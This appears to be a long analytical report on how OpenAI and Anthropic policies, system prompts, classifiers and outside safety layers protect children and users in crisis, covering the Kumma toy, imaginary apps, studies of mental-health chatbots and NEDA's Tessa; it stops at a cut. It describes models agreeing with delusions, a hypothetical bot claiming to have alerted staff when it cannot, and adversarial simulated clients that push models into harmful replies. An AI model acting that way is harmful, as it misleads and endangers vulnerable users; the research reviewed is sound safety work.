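OpenAI once examined each app before the public could use it. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) begins in February 2021, when the company clarified that it did not permit tweet and Instagram caption generators. Two weeks later it added detailed requirements that it applied case by case. By March 2022 it had reorganised the rules around App Review, and in June it sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements.

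OpenAI then ended the procedure in two steps. From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their apps but no longer had to wait for approval if they complied with the policies. From 9 November, they did not have to register their apps at all, and OpenAI would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, and demand for its models grew enormously. OpenAI had once reviewed tweet generators, but it let Kumma, a talking teddy bear for children, go on sale without asking to review it.

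Monitoring has advantages over review because it covers what an app does in use, including changes the developer makes after launch, and doesn't delay the many developers who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers to help ensure that its services do not harm minors. In Kumma's case, though, a consumer group bought a bear, talked to it and published the transcripts, and OpenAI acted the next day. OpenAI has not said that its classifiers flagged the bear before then.

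OpenAI's classifier could plausibly have missed Kumma's conversations about adult relationships, because such conversations break no rule in an app for adults. To flag them, the classifier would need some indication that the listener was a child, and Kumma had no setting for the user's age. OpenAI might have guessed that the user was a child from a system prompt about a teddy bear, if FoloToy wrote one, but a developer who wants to avoid attention can write a prompt that doesn't mention the toy.

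Crisis users are even harder to protect by monitoring for violations, because monitoring is meant to find people who break rules. A child who tells a toy that they want to die hasn't broken any rules, and a toy company whose bear responds by offering to play a game probably hasn't either.

### The rules of November 2026

OpenAI's current policies, which took effect on 20 November 2026, forbid anyone to use its services to promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Four other sets of rules matter for toys, therapy apps and helplines.

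The rule on licensed advice now applies to people who build or offer AI tools. They may not provide others with tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and they may not suggest that the AI holds professional credentials. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes the earlier wording, which prohibited the "provision" of such advice without specifying who must not provide it. The new text places the duty more clearly on the deployer. OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement", which might mean that a psychologist reads every reply or only that one helped to write the system prompt.

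The rule on high-stakes actions requires human review before software takes automated steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. It covers medicine and education, among other areas. A year earlier, the rule in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) mentioned only "decisions". The current version adds actions, transactions and submissions, which makes sense now that models can take actions as well as recommend them.

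OpenAI prohibits products from exposing minors to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content, from promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise to them, and from engaging them in sexual or violent role play. It does not tell a toy company to test its product in long conversations, pass on the child's age or show a helpline number.

Finally, OpenAI now requires any "model-access intermediary", a service that gives other companies direct access to its models, to get its approval. Using an OpenAI model for an app's own features does not by itself require approval. A platform that resells access would therefore need approval, but Kumma probably would not, even though its owners can choose between models.

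OpenAI's policies allow the developer of the homework app to add a classifier that scans pupils' messages for signs of self-harm. OpenAI prohibits customers from inferring people's emotions in schools and workplaces, but makes an exception for inferences that are necessary for medical or safety reasons.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has more precise rules about human review. It lists high-risk areas for recommendations, and the medical entry includes "assessing, diagnosing, or treating a mental health condition". In these areas, a qualified person must review the recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and must have the authority to change it. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence where the law requires one for the underlying activity. The deployer must also tell the recipient that AI helped produce the advice.

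Anthropic exempts general information and "wellness content", such as education on sleep, stress, nutrition or exercise. The exemption depends on what the app provides, not on what its makers call it. A meditation app that explains why people sleep badly is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it tells a user that their sleeplessness looks like depression and suggests a treatment. Users move between these subjects without warning, often in one message, so an app may briefly fall under the strict rule at a time when no qualified person is at work.

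### A crisis chatbot under both policies

Review before delivery suits a letter or a treatment plan, but not a live conversation. If the chatbot at the imaginary helpline with 2,000 users a week sent each user 20 replies, staff would have 40,000 replies to review. At one minute each, that would take about 667 hours, the full working week of 17 people. Staff would also have to cover nights, and every user would wait at least a minute for each reply. A charity with 17 trained people would do better to have them talk to users directly.

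However, a helpline bot does several different things, and the two policies treat them differently. Neither company has explained how its rules apply to this case, so the table gives one interpretation.

| What the bot does | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a helpline number and explains what happens on a call | Allowed | Allowed as general information |
| Asks directly about suicidal thoughts and keeps talking | Probably allowed, since trained volunteers without a licence do this | Unclear; it may count as assessing a mental health condition |
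| Decides that a user can wait for a counsellor | Human review needed | Review by a qualified person needed |
| Tells a user that they have depression and should try a certain treatment | A licensed professional must be involved | A qualified person must review the advice first |
| Sends the police to a user's home | Human review needed | Review needed if the decision rests on an assessment of the user |

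The second row matters most, because asking about suicide is the first step of QPR, the short training that gatekeepers receive. If Anthropic counts the question as an assessment, a deployer would breach its contract by running even a modest gatekeeper bot on Claude unless someone approved each message. If it does not, the bot can ask, listen and refer without that approval. The second reading is more sensible, because a teacher who asks a pupil about suicide is not making a diagnosis, and Anthropic's examples of medical recommendations mostly concern diagnosis and treatment. Still, small charities should not have to guess which reading applies, and Anthropic could settle it by adding one sentence.

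Anthropic's policy already has a provision that is useful for the third row, though perhaps it wasn't written with helplines in mind. Where the law permits, software may act without prior review when the outcome is wholly favourable to the person, such as granting eligibility for a healthcare service. On that reading, a bot could transfer any user straight to a counsellor, and a person would need to check only the decisions to make someone wait. This suits a crisis service, because a needless transfer takes ten minutes of a counsellor's time, while someone may die if a necessary one is missed. The fit is imperfect, because moving one caller to the front of a queue makes the others wait longer.

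A therapy app that treats depression in live chat seems to break Anthropic's rule as written if no clinician reads the replies before the patient does. Under OpenAI's vaguer rule, the same app might comply if a clinician supervised its design and read a sample of conversations. Anthropic's rule protects patients better if companies obey it, but by ruling out a whole kind of product, it gives developers a reason to describe their therapy apps as wellness apps.

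The OpenAI and Anthropic policies both forbid deployers from encouraging suicide, but neither requires every app to respond to a crisis, for example by detecting suicidal messages, offering a helpline or keeping the model's own referral in place. The condition suggested earlier, that a deployer may replace the helpline number with something better but not simply remove it, would be new to both policies.

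### Verification for biologists but not for helplines

Both companies vet customers in some fields. OpenAI reviews and approves national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. It may also grant other partners exceptions case by case, after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, and each exception applies only to the approved partner and use. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, and it negotiates special terms with some government customers. Neither company's usage policy mentions a comparable scheme for crisis apps.

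Anthropic's classifiers block some legitimate work in security and biology, so researchers in those fields have a reason to apply and prove who they are in exchange for fewer restrictions. But nobody stops a company from building a suicide helpline on a general-purpose model, so it has no reason to ask permission. A voluntary scheme for helplines would therefore attract careful charities but not careless start-ups.

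A scheme for crisis apps could give verified helplines permission to ask the direct questions that a cautious default discourages, or a flag from the provider's self-harm classifier with each reply. It could also give them a named contact at the provider and early warning of changes to the model. In exchange, the helplines would show who their counsellors are, what happens when the bot escalates a conversation, and how they tested the whole system. OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions already provide a legal form for such an agreement.

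### What prior review would cost

By spending an hour with Kumma in the summer of 2025, a reviewer could have found the same faults as PIRG before a child encountered them. Even the application form would have raised questions, since the toy had no stated age range, no age setting and a menu of models from different companies.

Providers have few enough toy customers to review each one's product, although the usual objection, that they have too many customers, is true of all apps together. The child-safety groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026 counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. At one working day per toy, a single reviewer could review 50 in ten weeks. Some would fail and need a second review, and many would share a model or a manufacturer. A company the size of OpenAI can afford these reviews.

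The burden on developers is more serious. A three-person company may run out of money while it waits for an answer, whereas a large one can wait or negotiate. Reviewers would also see the unreleased plans of companies that may compete with the provider's own products. OpenAI runs ChatGPT Health, for example, and a start-up with a similar idea might not want OpenAI to review it before launch. A time limit would help with the delay. If the provider has not answered within, say, two weeks, the developer could launch and face review afterwards. OpenAI used a similar arrangement for a fortnight in 2022. Confidentiality is harder to protect unless an independent body does the reviews.

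Privacy concerns support reviewing a toy before release more than they count against it. To monitor a toy in use, the provider has to run software over real children's conversations, and staff may sometimes have to read them. In a review, a reviewer can play the child, so no real child's conversations are needed. Review cannot replace monitoring, but it can catch some faults before anyone has to find them in children's transcripts.

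The main limitation of an approval scheme is that approval applies only to the product as it was when tested. Kumma's owners could change the model from a web page, and FoloToy apparently replaced the default within two weeks of the scandal. A parent could have learned little about the bear on Mistral Large from an approval of the bear on GPT-4o. A serious scheme would have to repeat its tests whenever the deployer changed the model or rewrote the system prompt, so it would need automated tests for minor changes and human testers for the rest.

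Reviewing only declared toys and crisis services would also miss the homework app, which is neither but may have more users in crisis than the helpline. Reviewing every API customer would be slow, expensive and mostly pointless. Better protection for these apps would combine strict minimum safeguards trained into the model with the two questions Anthropic asked when PIRG signed up, which were what it was building and whether the product was for minors. Developers can lie, but a lie would make it easy to justify suspending them later. Those who say their product is for minors could immediately receive the provider's guidance on children.

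### The limits of suspension

Suspension may have helped in FoloToy's case. The company lost its default model, stopped selling, and returned with a bear that passed PIRG's tests in two successive years. In 2025 PIRG also criticised a plastic bunny that Alilo makes for children as young as three. Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review", but in 2026 the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find knives and bleach. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it had seen no traffic from Alilo's internet domain, so it had no obvious account to suspend. Two companies are too few to show that suspension works, and FoloToy also had far more bad publicity, but the contrast is consistent with the view that losing access to a model makes a company take safety more seriously.

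But a suspension applies to an account, and a company can open another under a different name. Landymore raises this as one explanation for the GPT-5.1 options on FoloToy's portal, and PIRG's 15-minute bears show how little effort it would take. A company can also reach the model through an intermediary, and the provider may then not know that the intermediary's traffic comes from a toy. OpenAI's new approval rule could close this gap, but only if it requires intermediaries to identify their customers. A company can also change supplier. Kumma already offered a Mistral model beside OpenAI's, so the bear could have kept working after OpenAI's suspension.

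The provider loses technical control over a model's use when it publishes the weights. Each API request carries a key that identifies the customer, and the provider can suspend the customer by rejecting that key. A company that has downloaded the weights can run them on its own or rented servers, without a key and without sending the provider any messages. Meta could revoke a toy company's licence for Llama and sue, but the toy would keep talking in the meantime. Meta would first have to find out that the toy used Llama, which neither its monitoring nor the toy's packaging is likely to reveal.

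If a provider discovers that a model with downloadable weights handles suicidal users badly, it can train a better version and eventually withdraw the old one from its API, but it cannot replace the copies that other companies have downloaded. Those companies may also train the model further and weaken its safe behaviour, deliberately or by accident. The provider's best chance to protect crisis users therefore comes before release, and every later safeguard depends on the deployer. OpenAI has released some open-weight models, and Landymore mentions them as another possible source of FoloToy's chatbot. If FoloToy used one, the portal's label was wrong, but OpenAI's statement that it had revoked access was still true.

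Even where suspension works, it is a crude way to deal with a fault in a crisis service. Some children temporarily lost a toy when OpenAI cut off the teddy bear, but cutting off a helpline bot would leave people without a reply in the middle of a conversation about suicide. A provider that discovers a dangerous fault in such a service should be able to restrict new conversations first and replace the bot's answers with a message that directs users to a human counsellor. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy describes such an arrangement, although Anthropic does list warnings and limits on access as alternatives to suspension.

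Retailers can stop selling toys that model providers can't control. On 23 November 2026 more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed them to be safe. Many of the listings they found promoted toys for three-year-olds but gave the age range as 16 to 18. Eleven days later, International Business Times UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (2026) reported that Amazon was removing AI toys aimed at children. A retailer does not need to know which model a toy uses, so the removal affects both toys that use OpenAI's API and toys that run on downloaded models. It does not affect toys that makers sell directly, which is how PIRG bought its first Kumma.

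## System prompts as a safeguard: tests of mental-health chatbots

A small company that builds a mental-health chatbot on someone else's model usually can't retrain the model and may not be able to pay clinicians to read conversations. It can write a system prompt in an afternoon, and a good one helps a great deal, as the Claude.ai prompt did in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1. But the prompt may be the company's only safeguard, whereas Claude.ai has others if its prompt fails.

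### How a system prompt influences the model

The model receives the system prompt and the conversation as one text, with markers that show who wrote each part, and computes every word of its reply from all of it. No separate program checks the reply against the prompt. Unlike an administrator's privileges on a computer, to which developers sometimes compare it, a system prompt is not enforced in code. The model only learns in training to give the prompt priority, as Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, so it can fail to do so by accident or because a user manipulates it.

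Mu and colleagues also tested how many rules a model can follow at once. They added up to 20 simple rules to the prompt of a text-adventure game, each requiring certain text when a condition was met. They sent messages that should trigger the rules, without contradicting them or trying to trick the model. The models followed a few rules, but their pass rates approached zero as the number grew. Real prompts the researchers collected from two public chatbot libraries contained about five such rules on average. The models tested were from early 2025 or before, and Anthropic's long prompt for Claude.ai evidently works on a newer one. Even so, a developer who adds a rule after every incident should check whether the model still follows the old ones.

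Users may also ask for something the prompt forbids. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 system prompts and user requests that contradicted each other about format. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. The models followed such instructions 75 to 91% of the time when there was no contradiction, but when there was one, they followed the system prompt in only 10 to 46% of replies, depending on the model, and rarely mentioned the conflict.

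Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations and found that they followed the system prompt in about 85% of conflicts with the user. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing their results does not measure progress exactly. Stricter wording in the prompt helped some of the newer models but not others.

Neither study tested crisis conversations, and both used a single user message. A user in crisis who contradicts the system prompt is seldom attacking it. They may write "please stop giving me that number" after the third mention of a helpline. If the model complies, it breaks the developer's rule, but repeating the number may drive the user away. The developer should have decided in advance which is worse, but a short prompt rarely covers such cases.

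### A safety prompt for an imaginary app

Suppose a three-person company sells Lumen, a companion app for people who feel low. Its system prompt contains these lines:

> You are Lumen, a warm and patient companion.
> 1. Never describe methods of suicide or self-harm.
> 2. If the user mentions suicide, give them a crisis line for their country and keep talking.
> 3. Do not diagnose illnesses or recommend medicines.
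> 4. Do not agree with delusions.
> 5. If the user is in immediate danger, alert our staff.

This is a reasonable prompt, and it would prevent some failures.

| What could go wrong | Could the prompt prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The model gives a phone number and then changes the subject | Usually, through rule 2 |
| The model agrees that the user's neighbours are reading their thoughts | Sometimes, through rule 4 |
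| The user hints at suicide without mentioning it | Only if the model recognises the hint |
| The model gives an American number to a user in Poland | Only if the app tells the model where the user is |
| The app has trimmed the most alarming message from the history | No |
| The model breaks one of the rules | No, because nothing checks the reply |
| The provider's service fails in the middle of a conversation | No |
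| Staff need to know that a user is in danger | No, unless the company also builds an alert and someone answers it |

Rule 5 is the most dangerous line in the prompt. The model can only produce text unless the company connects it to another system, but it may still write that it has alerted the staff, because a reply that follows the instruction would include that claim. The user might then wait for help that nobody is sending.

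### Why instructions fade in long conversations

A 200-word system prompt makes up two thirds of the model's input after one 100-word user message, but less than 5% after 40 messages of that length. The prompt's influence may not shrink in proportion, but researchers have repeatedly found that models follow their instructions less closely as a conversation grows. One suspected cause is attention, the mechanism that gives some earlier words more influence than others on the next word. In a long conversation, the prompt's words share that influence with far more text.

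Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, measured the effect in current models. They had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a pupil with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. AI judges rated how strongly the pupil's symptoms still showed. The researchers then tried several ways of keeping the model in its role:

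| What the researchers added during the conversation | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder of the prompt | 22–27% |
| The whole description of the pupil again | 35–38% |
| A correction that a second model wrote after reading the latest messages | 87% |

None of these stopped the drift completely. The content of the reminder mattered more than its timing, since the researchers found no evidence that waiting for signs of drift worked better than a fixed schedule.

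More reassuringly, *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift levels off in long conversations, and that simple reminders lower the level at which it settles. A deployer could therefore repeat its most important safety lines at regular intervals with little effort. It should not judge the result by asking the chatbot to recite its rules, because Leins and colleagues note that models can still describe a role correctly after their behaviour has drifted from it. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) describes a similar gap between reproducing constraints and following them.

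Comparing safety rules to an ADHD persona probably overstates the danger of drift for some rules and understates it for others, because a model that drifts from its prompt tends to return to its default behaviour. If Lumen's model has learned in training never to describe suicide methods, drifting from rule 1 matters little. Drift matters much more for a helpline that wants its bot to ask every distressed user directly about suicide, as the QPR method requires, because a cautious model does not do this by default. Drift can also weaken harmful instructions. A homework tutor told to discuss only mathematics may become more responsive to a distressed pupil after an hour, but developers should not rely on this.

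### Tests of prompted models and finished apps

Researchers have tested models with no system prompt, models with a prompt the researchers wrote, and finished apps whose prompts they could not see. A model's failures without a prompt may disappear once a developer adds one, and an app's failures may come from the model, the prompt or the rest of the software. News reports often treat all three kinds of study as tests of "AI therapists".

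In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models a better prompt than most companies would write. They condensed ten clinical guidelines and therapy manuals into instructions such as not to stigmatise clients, go along with delusions or enable suicidal thoughts. Drawing on the expertise of a psychiatrist in the team, they then wrote ten test messages, two each for suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive disorder. In some trials, the models were given part of a transcript from a real therapy session before the test message.

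The prompt greatly improved the models' answers, but fewer than 80% were appropriate overall. Sixteen human therapists who took the same test gave appropriate answers 93% of the time. The models almost always responded appropriately to mania, and did so about 80% of the time for suicidal thoughts. On delusions, GPT-4o and the largest Llama model gave appropriate answers only about 45% of the time. One test message came from a user who believed they were dead, and none of the models said that the user was alive. The delusion results are why the table for Lumen has only "sometimes" beside rule 4.

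Moore and colleagues also sent the ten messages to five commercial chatbots that people use for therapy or emotional support. The bots answered appropriately only about half the time, significantly less often than GPT-4o with the researchers' prompt. Noni, a bot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, had the lowest rate of appropriate answers, about 40%. Ten answers per bot are too few to rank them, and the researchers could not see the companies' prompts. Still, a user can't assume that a product sold as a therapist is safer than a general model with careful instructions.

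Other tests of finished apps found similar faults. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* reports that none of the therapy chatbots consistently recommended professional help to a user too depressed to get out of bed or look after themselves. All of them suggested contacting someone when the user reported passive suicidal thoughts, and many supplied a hotline number, but often only after the user asked how to reach a person. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, cite a 2025 study by Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski. The apps in that study fell short of the researchers' standards as suicidal messages escalated, and they frequently failed to give a correct local emergency number unless the tester asked again.

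A deployer can fix the missing phone number without a better model. Its software can look up the user's country and display the right number, whatever the model answers. Companies that leave this to the prompt are using an unreliable method when ordinary code would work well.

Results look worse still when models are tested without these products around them, but they are harder to apply to real apps. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tested four models on 17 scenarios about exhausted family carers, and the models' crisis-detection scores ranged from 11.8% to 44.8%. The test is small, and Madad works for a company that makes an AI product for carers. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used simulated clients that kept changing their approach to make the model do something harmful, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time against all eight models. Ordinary users will see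 far fewer failures, because this test measures a worst case.

Better prompts seem to reduce many kinds of faults without removing them. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a study of unintended habits models pick up from their training data, reports that Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced these habits in Claude models but did not solve the problem. Moore's results and Anthropic's own figures show the same pattern, so a developer should expect a good prompt to leave some failures for another safeguard to catch.

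### What a safety layer outside the model adds

Such a safeguard can run as separate software that reads the conversation alongside the main model. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, describe one that they built at the health company Sword Health. It works in three steps:

1. A small classifier reads each user message together with the whole conversation so far and labels it as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others. The researchers tuned it to miss as little as possible.
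2. If the classifier flags a message, a larger model (GPT-5-chat) checks whether the danger is real. It rules out metaphors and exaggerations, for instance, or a past event with no sign of current risk.
3. If the larger model confirms the danger, the software adds a crisis protocol to the main model's input before it writes the next reply. The protocol tells the model to acknowledge what the user has said, ask for clarification if the risk is ambiguous, and use suitable language to direct the user to help.

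The researchers tested the layer on conversations with simulated users whose stories came from real posts about mental health. GPT-5-chat and a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, served as the chatbot. Each conversation ran normally until the layer first confirmed a danger, then continued in two versions, with and without the layer. Five psychologists rated the conversations without knowing that the study compared two conditions.

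The layer missed 8% of the risky conversations and raised a false alarm in 15% of the safe ones. With it, the estimated chance that a model responded to a crisis as the psychologists wanted rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen. The much weaker model thus did about as well as the stronger one, which matters to companies that can't afford the best model.

The layer did less well on timing. In about a fifth of the risky conversations, it recognised the danger at least two messages after the first psychologist did. The psychologists also often disagreed about which message first showed the danger, but a user in acute danger may stop writing before the layer recognises it.

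The comparison also lacks a condition that a small company would want to see, a model with the same crisis protocol in its system prompt from the start. The third step is itself a prompt, which the software adds only when the user seems to be in danger, and Areias and colleagues compared this only with no layer at all. The improvement may therefore come from detecting the danger, from delivering the instructions at the right moment, or simply from having good instructions. In the ADHD study, the timing of reminders made no clear difference, which suggests that content could account for much of the improvement here. Areias and colleagues argue that prompting alone is insufficient and cite a study in which more than a third of replies were inappropriate despite system prompts on how to respond to suicide risk. That supports their view, but the study used a different prompt on a different model,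 so it can't show how well this protocol would work as a system prompt.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a general app. If the layer's error rates stayed the same in the imaginary casual app with a million weekly users, it would correctly flag 1,380 of the 1,500 people in crisis and wrongly flag about 150,000 others. The real number of false alarms should be much lower, because the safe test conversations were about mental health, and conversations about homework rarely look as much like a crisis. The consequence of a false alarm is also mild if the layer only makes the model ask a careful question. But the researchers did not measure how false alarms affected safe conversations, and a pupil may stop using an AI tutor that keeps asking about self-harm.

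### Rules that clinicians can read

Sword Health's layer relies on models to judge the danger, so a developer can't always find out why it missed something. Lyu and colleagues, at the University of California, Irvine, tried a more transparent method. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology agreed on four rules for a chatbot's replies. The chatbot must give a crisis resource when the user is in crisis or talks about self-harm, and refer the user to a professional when distress is at least moderate. The other two rules forbid instructions on taking medicines and any encouragement of self-harm or disordered eating.

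A language model first answers 15 factual questions about the exchange, such as whether the user has mentioned a means of suicide. Ordinary code answers a sixteenth question by searching the reply for the numbers 988 and 911. A program then applies the four rules to these facts, so a developer can trace every decision to a rule and a fact. When the program can't establish a fact, it assumes the more dangerous possibility.

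The researchers compared this system with an AI judge, the same language model applying the same rules directly. On the rule about crisis resources, each missed 2 of the 13 violations the clinicians identified. The rule-based system raised false alarms on 48% of the other 81 items, and the judge on 28%. Because there were only 13 violations, the true miss rate for either method could be anywhere from about 2% to 45%.

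The AI judge also flagged replies as missing a crisis number when they already had one. In a larger sample, it did this for 55 of the 65 replies that contained a number. When the researchers asked the same model whether each reply contained a crisis resource, it answered correctly for 54 of those 55. A text search never makes this error, so developers should use plain code for anything code can check and leave only the ambiguous questions to a model.

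The rule-based system was too cautious to be practical. When the researchers tested it on 500 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, it blocked 16% of the replies and added a referral to most of the others, leaving only 56 unchanged. The researchers conclude that the system is not ready for deployment. It also checks one exchange at a time, so it could miss a danger that becomes clear only over several messages.

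| Safeguard | Test | Missed crises or violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword Health's layer | 400 simulated conversations | 8% | 15% |
| Lyu and colleagues' rules | 94 single exchanges | 2 of 13 | 48% |
| AI judge with the same rules | The same 94 exchanges | 2 of 13 | 28% |

These rates come from different material, so we can't use them to tell which safeguard is best. But the table shows that an outside layer also misses people in danger, and that the most cautious design listed caught no more violations than the AI judge.

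### Ready-made classifiers for developers

Few small companies will build a system like Sword Health's, but they can download a classifier. In March 2026 OpenAI published safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, its open-weight text classifier, which checks whether a message breaks a written policy that the developer supplies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six topics the policies cover: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent role play, and age-restricted goods. None of them is named for suicide or self-harm, so Lumen's developers would have to write that policy themselves.

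The policies mainly describe content that a teenager shouldn't see. A crisis classifier also has to recognise a person who needs help, even when their message isn't harmful content, such as "I can't do this any more". Meta's Llama Guard does cover suicide, but a developer who uses either tool still has to decide how the chatbot responds to a flagged message and build that response.

OpenAI calls its policies "a starting point" and recommends combining them with other safeguards. Its announcement gives no rates of missed crises or false alarms, so a deployer would have to measure these on its own conversations.

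A policy for gpt-oss-safeguard is also a prompt, but it sets an easier task than Lumen's system prompt does. The classifier only has to answer one question, without keeping up a warm character or a long conversation. If it answers badly, the main model may still respond well. The benefit of using both depends on their failing in different cases.

### The study of 20,000 real conversations

The best evidence on how two safeguards work together comes from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the American company Slingshot AI. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations between Ash and real users, half from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six researchers worked for Slingshot, and the others were at Northwestern University and New York University.

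Slingshot trained the model behind Ash on anonymised psychotherapy data and expert-annotated examples, rather than giving a general model a therapist's prompt. A separate classifier screens for suicidal thoughts and self-harm and displays a banner with crisis resources, independently of what the model writes.

The researchers used an AI judge to find conversations that might involve suicide or self-harm, because reading all 20,000 would have taken too long. Ash's classifier had already caught 456 of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. Clinicians read the remaining 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The model had offered crisis resources in 77 of those, and the other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

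The classifier thus missed at least 15% of the confirmed or presumed risks among the flagged conversations, even if all 456 of its detections were correct. The model caught nearly all the cases the classifier missed. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for their self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not react, but the model recognised the code from the earlier conversation and gave crisis resources. A deployer that replaced a capable model's judgement with a classifier would miss such cases.

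Slingshot's headline failure rate is 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. The rate is this low partly because the 800 include conversations in which clinicians found no risk. Among the 80 confirmed cases that reached the clinicians, the failure rate was almost 4%. The AI judge may also have missed some risks.

To check for this, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's or the classifier's verdicts. They found six that involved a risk, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. The researchers calculate that Ash fails in at most 0.5% of conversations. But only 1% of the sample involved a risk, so a 0.5% failure rate could mean that Ash fails in half of the conversations where someone is in danger. The true failure rate in those conversations is probably much lower, but six cases are too few to confirm it.

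The researchers also counted any conversation with crisis resources as a success, whatever else the model wrote. In one of the three failures, the model calmed the user without giving a phone number, and the user later reported that the urge to self-harm had gone. This measure can therefore underrate a helpful conversation or overrate a poor one, and the researchers make a similar point. Everyone in the sample had agreed to share data for research, and these users may differ from those who refused.

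### Ash against general models

Stamatis and colleagues also compared Ash's model with six general ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. None had a system prompt, and Ash ran without its classifier and banner. The researchers sent each model prompts from a published test about suicide and self-harm and used an AI judge to flag potentially harmful replies. It flagged 0.4% of Ash's replies, 8% of Gemini's and 29% of GPT-5.2's.

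When the researchers added that the request was "for a presentation", Ash's rate rose to 10%, about the same as Gemini's. Special training therefore gives a large advantage on plain requests, but a simple excuse removes much of it. Ash also directly answered only about 5% of the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as how many people die by suicide each year. The researchers acknowledge that this could reflect indiscriminate avoidance as well as good clinical judgement.

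The comparison favours Ash in a more basic way, because no sensible company would sell GPT-5.2 as a therapist without writing a prompt for it. The researchers concede that they compared only the models, and they call the performance of well-configured products built on the general models "a separate question worth further study". This is the question that matters most to a company choosing between a specialised model and a general one with good safeguards.

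The study's one direct test of a safety prompt can't settle that question either, because GPT-5 responded appropriately to nearly 100% of some plainly unsafe requests even without the prompt, which left almost no room for improvement. Moore and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which Therabot, a chatbot trained on mental-health dialogues, reduced symptoms more than a place on a waiting list did. But the researchers had excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, added a crisis classifier, and had clinicians review every message, so the trial can't show how much protection the training gave.

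### An experiment that would separate the three

Prompts, outside layers and special training each have favourable evidence, but no study reviewed here tested all three on the same model. To compare them directly, researchers could take one open-weight model and train a second version of it for mental health. They would run both versions with and without a carefully written system prompt, and with and without an outside layer. They would test all eight combinations with the same simulated users, in short and long conversations.

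Clinicians who didn't know which combination they were reading would count the missed crises and false alarms and rate the replies. The test would need many ordinary conversations as well as crises, because a safeguard that treats everybody as suicidal would score perfectly on crises alone. It would also need enough crises to detect rare failures, a problem every deployer faces when testing a model. Preferably, nobody running the experiment would sell any of the safeguards.

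A ninth version should be tested with Sword Health's crisis protocol in its system prompt from the first message. If it did as well as the version with the outside layer, small companies could get most of the benefit by adding some text to their system prompts. If the layer did clearly better, its detection or timing would be worth paying for. If the specially trained model did well without either, the strongest case would be for providers to include that training in their general models, because every product built on those models would then inherit it.

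The result may differ between models. Sword Health's layer helped Qwen more than twice as much as it helped GPT-5-chat, and a better-trained model may gain less from any addition. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiment on at least one weak model and one strong one. They would then have to audit the best combination in real use, as Slingshot did with Ash, because simulated users are unlikely to invent a private code of shapes and colours.

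## Tessa: a helpline chatbot changed by its vendor

An audit like Slingshot's describes an app as it was when the conversations took place, and its maker can change the app afterwards. The company that ran Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the American eating-disorders charity NEDA, added generative AI to it after researchers had tested it in a randomised trial. In May 2023, Tessa gave dieting advice to a woman who had struggled with an eating disorder for years.

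### The end of the helpline

NEDA had run a helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. NEDA considered it a referral service, not a crisis line. But contacts more than doubled after the pandemic began, and many of the people contacting it were suicidal, suffering abuse or in a medical emergency. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply.

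On 31 March 2023, days after the helpline's staff notified NEDA they had formed a union, NEDA's leaders told them the helpline would close. NEDA denies that the union was the reason and cites call volume, legal liability and insurance premiums. On a recorded call, the chair of its board told the staff to expect "a transition to Tessa" around 1 June. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later told VentureBeat that the charity had never intended Tessa to replace the helpline, but the chair's statement had given the staff good reason to think so.

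### The version in the trial

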